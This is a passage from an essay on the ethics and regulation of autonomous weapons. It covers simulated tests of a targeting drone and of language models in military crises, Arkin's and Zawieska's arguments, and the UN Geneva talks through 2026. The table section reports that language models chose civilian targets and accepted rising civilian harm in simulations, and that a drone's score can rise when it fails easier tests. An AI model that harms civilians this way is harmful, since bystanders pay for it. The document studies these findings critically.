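In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) report another ASIMOV-style test, funded by DARPA. They put a simulated drone through 215 versions of a mission to find and report military targets such as a mobile radar. The drone recognised military objects and bystanders well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in easy conditions, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

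So the drone could detect the civilians but gave too little weight to their presence, which is almost the reverse of the governor's problem. The team's conditions for engagement all concern whether the drone has identified its target properly, and none concerns who is near the target. A governor with one extra prohibition might have prevented many of these errors, which is a point in Arkin's favour.

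However, a drone can raise its score by failing a test, so a commander who looked only at the score would prefer the worse performance. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. The drone's score for a group of tests is the lowest difficulty among those it passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share it passed. In the paper's worked example, a drone that passes tests of difficulty 30 and 80 scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails the easier test, its score rises to 80 and its confidence falls to 50 per cent.

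Other researchers have tested language models, which armed forces are considering as advisers to commanders. The results are mixed:

| Study | What the models did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *ARMOR 2025* | Answered questions on military rules | The best scored above 93 per cent in most categories, but models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners |
| Drinkall | Chose actions in 90 simulated crises | All three models chose civilian targets |
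| *WARBENCH* | Made decisions in 136 scenarios | All the models had gaps in legal compliance, and disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations |

The models in *ARMOR 2025* (2026) included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are far behind those of late 2026. *WARBENCH* (2026) covered newer ones. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. The differences among them were large, with LLaMA choosing an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. Fear and anger presumably did not cause this, so a machine without emotions is not necessarily restrained.

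Drinkall compared models with one another, and Diller and colleagues tested no human pilots. Neither study therefore shows whether machines do better or worse than soldiers, the subject of Arkin's argument.

Although this question remains open, both sides in Ukraine have already deployed drones capable of advanced targeting (Sheehan, 2025, *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*).

### Zawieska's objections

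In her chapter for UNODA, Zawieska thinks that ethics is a human task, which people have to keep working at even though they often fall short. She criticizes two positions in the debate. Some people take it for granted that humans behave ethically and robots do not. Others give up on human morality and conclude that the world needs ethical robots.

Zawieska first disputes the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. She quotes Arkin's prediction that "Warfare will continue and autonomous robots will ultimately be deployed in its conduct." Arkin repeats the idea in his 2017 chapter, where he writes that many experts consider lethal autonomous robots "inevitable and imminent", citing only his own book. Zawieska answers that people have yet to decide whether to deploy such robots. Her answer was too simple even in 2017, because weapons that fit Arkin's definition were already in service.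 But the existence of some autonomous weapons does not make every kind inevitable, and calling a weapon inevitable lets its supporters avoid justifying it.

Arkin still makes the assumption. In the later paper, he and his colleagues mention the pacifist argument that all war is unethical, then turn to the law because war has persisted throughout history.

She next argues that weapons which reduce deaths and war crimes would make war "more palatable for its perpetrators", because the perpetrators would feel less responsible for the victims. She offers no evidence for this, and the same could be said of body armour or remotely piloted drones, but it is still a serious possibility. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin compares conduct within a war and leaves out how many wars there are.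 Elke Schwarz made a related argument in her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2026). She wants people to ask whether current choices will lead to a more violent future, not just how to make weapons comply with the law.

Zawieska also doubts that designers have much practical reason to restrain their weapons, since the main aim of military research is tactical superiority. The Pentagon has since paid for some work on restraint, but not much by its standards. The New Republic reported a budget request for one such program, ASIMOV, of $5 million in 2024 and $22 million in 2025.

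Her most unusual objection is about the language engineers use. They describe people as "complex systems" or "goal-based mechanisms", and Arkin's book refers to "ethical processing". In her view, people can now debate whether machines could uphold ethical principles because they have begun to see themselves as machines, not because machines have become more like people. The second part of this claim is less convincing now that language models can discuss a moral problem at length. Arkin is also more careful than she suggests, since he says that robots have no free will and are unlikely to be moral agents any time soon.

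But the habit she describes is real and has spread. In Diller and colleagues' worked example of vehicle recognition, "ethical difficulty" depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day, which can make a vehicle hard to see without making it hard to know whether to destroy it.

Finally, Zawieska denies that people generally behave unethically. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 provides evidence for this, and also for Arkin's worries. About a tenth of the troops admitted to mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Self-reports probably understate the problem, but those who admitted it were still a minority. However, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, which gives some support to Arkin's idea of a robot witness.

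Arkin's claim is comparative, so it doesn't require misconduct to be the norm. If soldiers acted lawfully in 990 of 1,000 encounters and a robot did so in 999, the robot would still be better, even though the soldiers were behaving well.

### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test that comparison by giving the same thousand simulated encounters to soldiers, to an autonomous weapon, and to soldiers whose own weapons had a governor fitted. The governor's logic doesn't require a machine to be the one proposing to fire. The researchers would have to count missed military targets as well as dead civilians, because a weapon that never fired would kill no civilians. They would also need lawyers to judge proportionality, who would sometimes disagree. If the autonomous weapon did best, Arkin would be right for those conditions. If the soldiers with governors did best, his research would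 support keeping soldiers in charge and equipping them better.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, argues that which side bears the burden of proof depends on the class of argument. That seems right here. Anyone who wants to field a weapon on the grounds that it will make fewer mistakes should have to show that it will.

Zawieska's main objection would stand whatever such a trial showed. Suppose a human officer had faced the convoy and chosen the same bomb and release point as the governor. The risk to the people in the taxi would have been the same, and so would the conduct by Arkin's measure. Zawieska would still see a difference, because the officer would have decided that these particular people's deaths were acceptable and would have to answer for that decision.

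Arkin could reply that people had decided in his case too. The governor permits an attack only while somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and people set the limit on civilian harm in advance. But they set that limit for a category of target, without considering the taxi. Counting errors cannot settle whether that is enough, because it is a moral question.

Zawieska's objection, applied consistently, would also condemn much of ordinary warfare, because artillery officers kill people they have never considered individually. And if machines turned out to kill fewer civilians, keeping the decision in human hands would mean accepting the extra deaths, and she does not say how many she would accept.

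## The volume's part in the Geneva talks, and whether a treaty could hold

The UNODA volume came out shortly before the GGE met, and there is little evidence that it influenced the delegates. A limited search by title found no GGE document or scholarly article that cites it. This is weak evidence, because diplomats seldom cite what they read and a title search misses many citations, but the records of the first session also show little sign of the volume's influence.

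Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists ten working papers, one from Gill and nine from states or groups of states. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, explains in *Report on Activities* (2018) that only states could submit papers and that they did so before the session, so the volume's absence from the list is weak evidence of its role in the talks. The speakers are better evidence. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, none of the five chapter authors sat on any of the four panels, and the ICRC's panellist was Kathleen Lawand, not Davison. Scharre spoke from the floor on 15 November but didn't mention the volume or the lessons from past arms control that fill the second half of his chapter.

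When delegates returned in April 2018 to work on a description of LAWS, they used a compilation of views from states' statements and working papers, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting.

### The same arguments from other people

The panels covered technology, military effects, law and ethics, and cross-cutting matters, much as the volume did. Gill asked states about the same subjects in his three-page "food-for-thought" paper. He had praised mixing disciplines in this way in his introduction to the volume, so the resemblance probably came from how he wanted to run the talks, with little influence from the chapters.

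According to *Losing control*, a daily report from the session (Acheson, 2017), Lawand made nearly the same argument as Davison. Like him, she was worried about weapons that learn. She added that if each state reviews its own weapons, they may reach different conclusions, and some will go ahead with few limits while others hold back.

Christopher Korpela, a lieutenant colonel at West Point, defended Arkin's hopes. He told delegates that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm by giving a clearer picture of the battlefield and by engaging a single combatant. Egypt asked whether biased programming might instead increase casualties, and Sierra Leone asked who would be responsible when a system malfunctioned. Korpela repeated his point about a clearer picture but did not address malfunctions. Alan Brown, a British lieutenant colonel, was less hopeful about the machines of 2017. He said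 a robot in a city would struggle to open a door, let alone tell a child from a combatant.

Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur took a position close to Zawieska's, saying that a robot could imitate responsibility or compassion without understanding what was at stake. Patrick Bezombes, a French brigadier, wanted the GGE to consider only future weapons that escape human control. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected, and Switzerland pointed out that existing technology helps show how a system can comply with the law. Participants in the talks therefore also disagreed about which weapons already count as autonomous, a question Lele found difficult to settle.

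Stability, Scharre's main subject, got less attention and had no panel of its own. When Egypt asked how the weapons would affect parity among states, one panellist said it was too early to tell, and Gill left the question for later discussions.

Most of the volume's arguments had other advocates at the session, which also included a view that the volume had left out. According to Wareham, Sean Legassick of Google DeepMind said his company supported a ban.

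The volume mainly collected positions that its authors or their employers already held. Davison says he drew on earlier ICRC documents, Arkin acknowledges that parts of his chapter had appeared in his 2009 book, and Scharre cites his 2016 report on the risks of autonomous weapons. If a delegate later repeated Davison's argument, nobody could now tell whether it came from the chapter, from Lawand's talk or from the ICRC's papers of 2015 and 2016.

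The nearest thing to evidence that the volume influenced the talks is in the eleven guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019. One is that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, as Davison and the ICRC had argued. Another is that the technology should not be anthropomorphised, a habit that Zawieska had criticised at length. A third is that the CCW is an appropriate framework because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations, and Gill had written almost the same thing in his introduction. Gill also chaired the GGE in 2018, when it drafted most of the principles, so he is the most likely link between the volume and the talks. But he could have shared his opinions there even if the volume had never been published.

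### What the first session settled

Nakamitsu had seen an "emergent consensus" against leaving decisions to attack entirely to machines, and it continued in the Geneva talks. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) reports that every state in the discussion accepted that the law of war applied and that people must keep some degree of control. The states disagreed about how much control people should keep, over which functions, and whether any of this required a treaty.

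Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the states calling for a ban, bringing the total to 22. The Non-Aligned Movement, with more than 100 members, called for negotiations on new law. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration and a non-binding code of conduct. The United States rejected both a declaration and a treaty, and opposed setting a fixed minimum of human control for all weapons. Russia wanted to proceed by "little steps".

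Britain thought it was too early to ban weapons that nobody had defined, and Israel thought it was too early to define them. Acheson called this a catch-22, and the complaint was fair because either objection was enough to stop a ban under the consensus rule. China's position is harder to establish, because Acheson lists it among the states that supported a binding ban on Wednesday, while Wareham lists it among those that opposed any action at this stage on Thursday.

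The GGE adopted its report on Friday evening. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the group agreed that the law of war applies fully to LAWS, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that its work should not hamper civilian research. It set itself three tasks for 2018: characterising the weapons, studying how people and machines interact in their development and use, and identifying possible policy options "without prejudging policy outcomes". This order is close to the one in Gill's introduction, which puts concepts before policy.

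Most states found the draft unambitious, and Gill told them that he shared their disappointment from a national perspective. A week later the CCW's parties welcomed the conclusions and gave the group ten more days in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). SIPRI judged that the session had produced no substantive decisions.

### Why some bans last

Scharre's unused chapter material is directly relevant to the GGE's aim. He asked why some attempts to control weapons, from antiquity to the present, had worked. Treaties alone do not explain these successes, because states have broken treaties in wartime and have also shown restraint without them. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew the saw-backed bayonet, which opposing troops believed caused horrific injuries, although no treaty required it to.

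He thinks the strongest restraint is reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind. All the major powers had chemical weapons in the Second World War but did not use them against one another in battle. Japan used them against China, which had none.

Simple rules have the best record, because a treaty helps by making clear what each side should refrain from. Complicated rules have had some success when they limit which weapons a state may build, but they have done worse when they limit how armies may use a weapon in wartime. Scharre's examples of such wartime rules include the CCW's own rules on landmines. A treaty is also more likely to hold if only a few states can make the weapon, because one or two refusals can make a treaty fail even when most states want it.

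States also weigh how horrible a weapon seems against how useful it is. The ban on chemical weapons, which are terrible but rarely decisive, has largely held, while nuclear weapons, which are far worse but decisive, have spread. No ban achieves perfect compliance, so its members must be able to tolerate some cheating. They need some way to see what the others are doing, though not always inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the ban on such weapons, reportedly in part because it assumed the Americans were doing the same.

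The advantage of banning a weapon in advance is that armies do not yet depend on it, but nobody knows how useful or how horrible it will be. Technology may also develop in ways the drafters did not foresee. Scharre therefore recommends basing rules on a weapon's intended purpose rather than its technical features.

The CCW's 1995 protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It sets no technical limits, so a new type of laser designed to do this would still be banned. In 1899, by contrast, states meeting in The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany released gas from canisters at Ypres in 1915, in its first large-scale gas attack, and argued that the ban covered only projectiles.

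Scharre draws the contrast too sharply, because the 1899 declaration also referred to purpose. It covered projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, which left a loophole for shells that also did something else. The drafters of the laser protocol closed that loophole. But better wording would probably not have saved the gas ban, since both sides later fired gas shells that it plainly covered. The difference in the weapons' military value probably matters more than the drafting. France and Germany developed gas hoping it would win the war, whereas Scharre counts blinding lasers among the weapons of limited military value.

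### Applying the lessons to software

A treaty could follow the ban on blinding lasers by prohibiting weapons designed to select and attack people without human intervention. Such a rule would be fairly simple and based on the weapon's intended purpose. The ICRC's other proposals, such as limits on the area and duration of each use, fit Scharre's lessons less well. These limits make sense if the aim is to keep a commander's legal judgement sound, as Davison wants, but they are complicated, and complicated rules have a poorer record in wartime. Neither Davison nor Scharre discusses this tension between their chapters.

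Checking compliance would be harder still. Two armies could buy the same drone but configure its software differently, so that one army's drones require an operator to approve each target and the other's do not. The drones would look identical, and an engineer could remove the approval step by changing a setting. Scharre notes that outsiders cannot observe software and that this could be a challenge for any agreement, but he offers no solution.

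Wareham reports that two experts on the 2017 technology panel were more optimistic. They thought states could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry. But a state that has destroyed its chemical stocks needs time and factories to replace them, whereas it could pass a software inspection and install the forbidden version the next day. Inspectors might learn more from records of who approved each attack, although an army at war would be reluctant to hand those over and could falsify them. The laser protocol also lacks verification provisions, but states had much less reason to cheat on it.

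### From guiding principles to "elaborate"

The 2019 principles were the GGE's main product for several years. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* shows that delegates were still discussing whether existing law was enough. The next group could not agree on a report for the 2021 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE a more definite task, to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), so it could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

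The result was the "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised between sessions. It characterises LAWS, roughly, as weapons combined with other technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening in those tasks. Davison's 2017 definition was very similar. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American term, "judgment", with "control", the term that the ICRC and many states prefer. "Context-appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, as the United States had asked in 2017. It also rules out treating a brief glance at a screen as enough in every context, at least if states apply it honestly.

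In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a set of elements by consensus, and the review conference in November had to decide what to do with them. According to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

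The 128 parties agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expects the process to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states could allow but regulate. Whether the instrument will be legally binding remains open.

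### How Scharre's conditions have fared

Acheson already counted a majority for a binding instrument in 2017, nine years before around 100 countries backed one at the review conference, so the number of supporters was never the main obstacle. The missing support is from states that have the technology, which fits Scharre's claims about holdouts and military value. The consensus rule exaggerates the holdouts' effect, though, since even a state with no autonomous weapons could have used it to block a treaty.

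Most of the advantage of acting early has gone. In 2017 the campaign wanted states to negotiate a ban by the end of 2019. When diplomats met in November 2026, alarm was growing about the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Reuters. Armies that have come to rely on a weapon will be harder to persuade to give it up. But governments now have to guess less about what the weapons do, and the need to guess was Scharre's other worry about banning them in advance.

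Fear of retaliation has not produced much visible restraint. In Ukraine, each side probably worries more about falling behind in drone targeting than about provoking the other. This could change, as it did with gas. European armies used it in the First World War but held back in the Second, after learning that it caused great suffering without giving either side a decisive advantage. If autonomous weapons turn out to be decisive, that precedent gives little reason to expect restraint. Scharre's claims about transparency remain untested because there is no treaty yet to violate.

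Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the current UN framework. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties that way, and Scharre counts both among the successes of arms control. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, much as his argument about military value would predict. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States could bind many countries and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but its members nearest to Russia would face the same pressure to leave.
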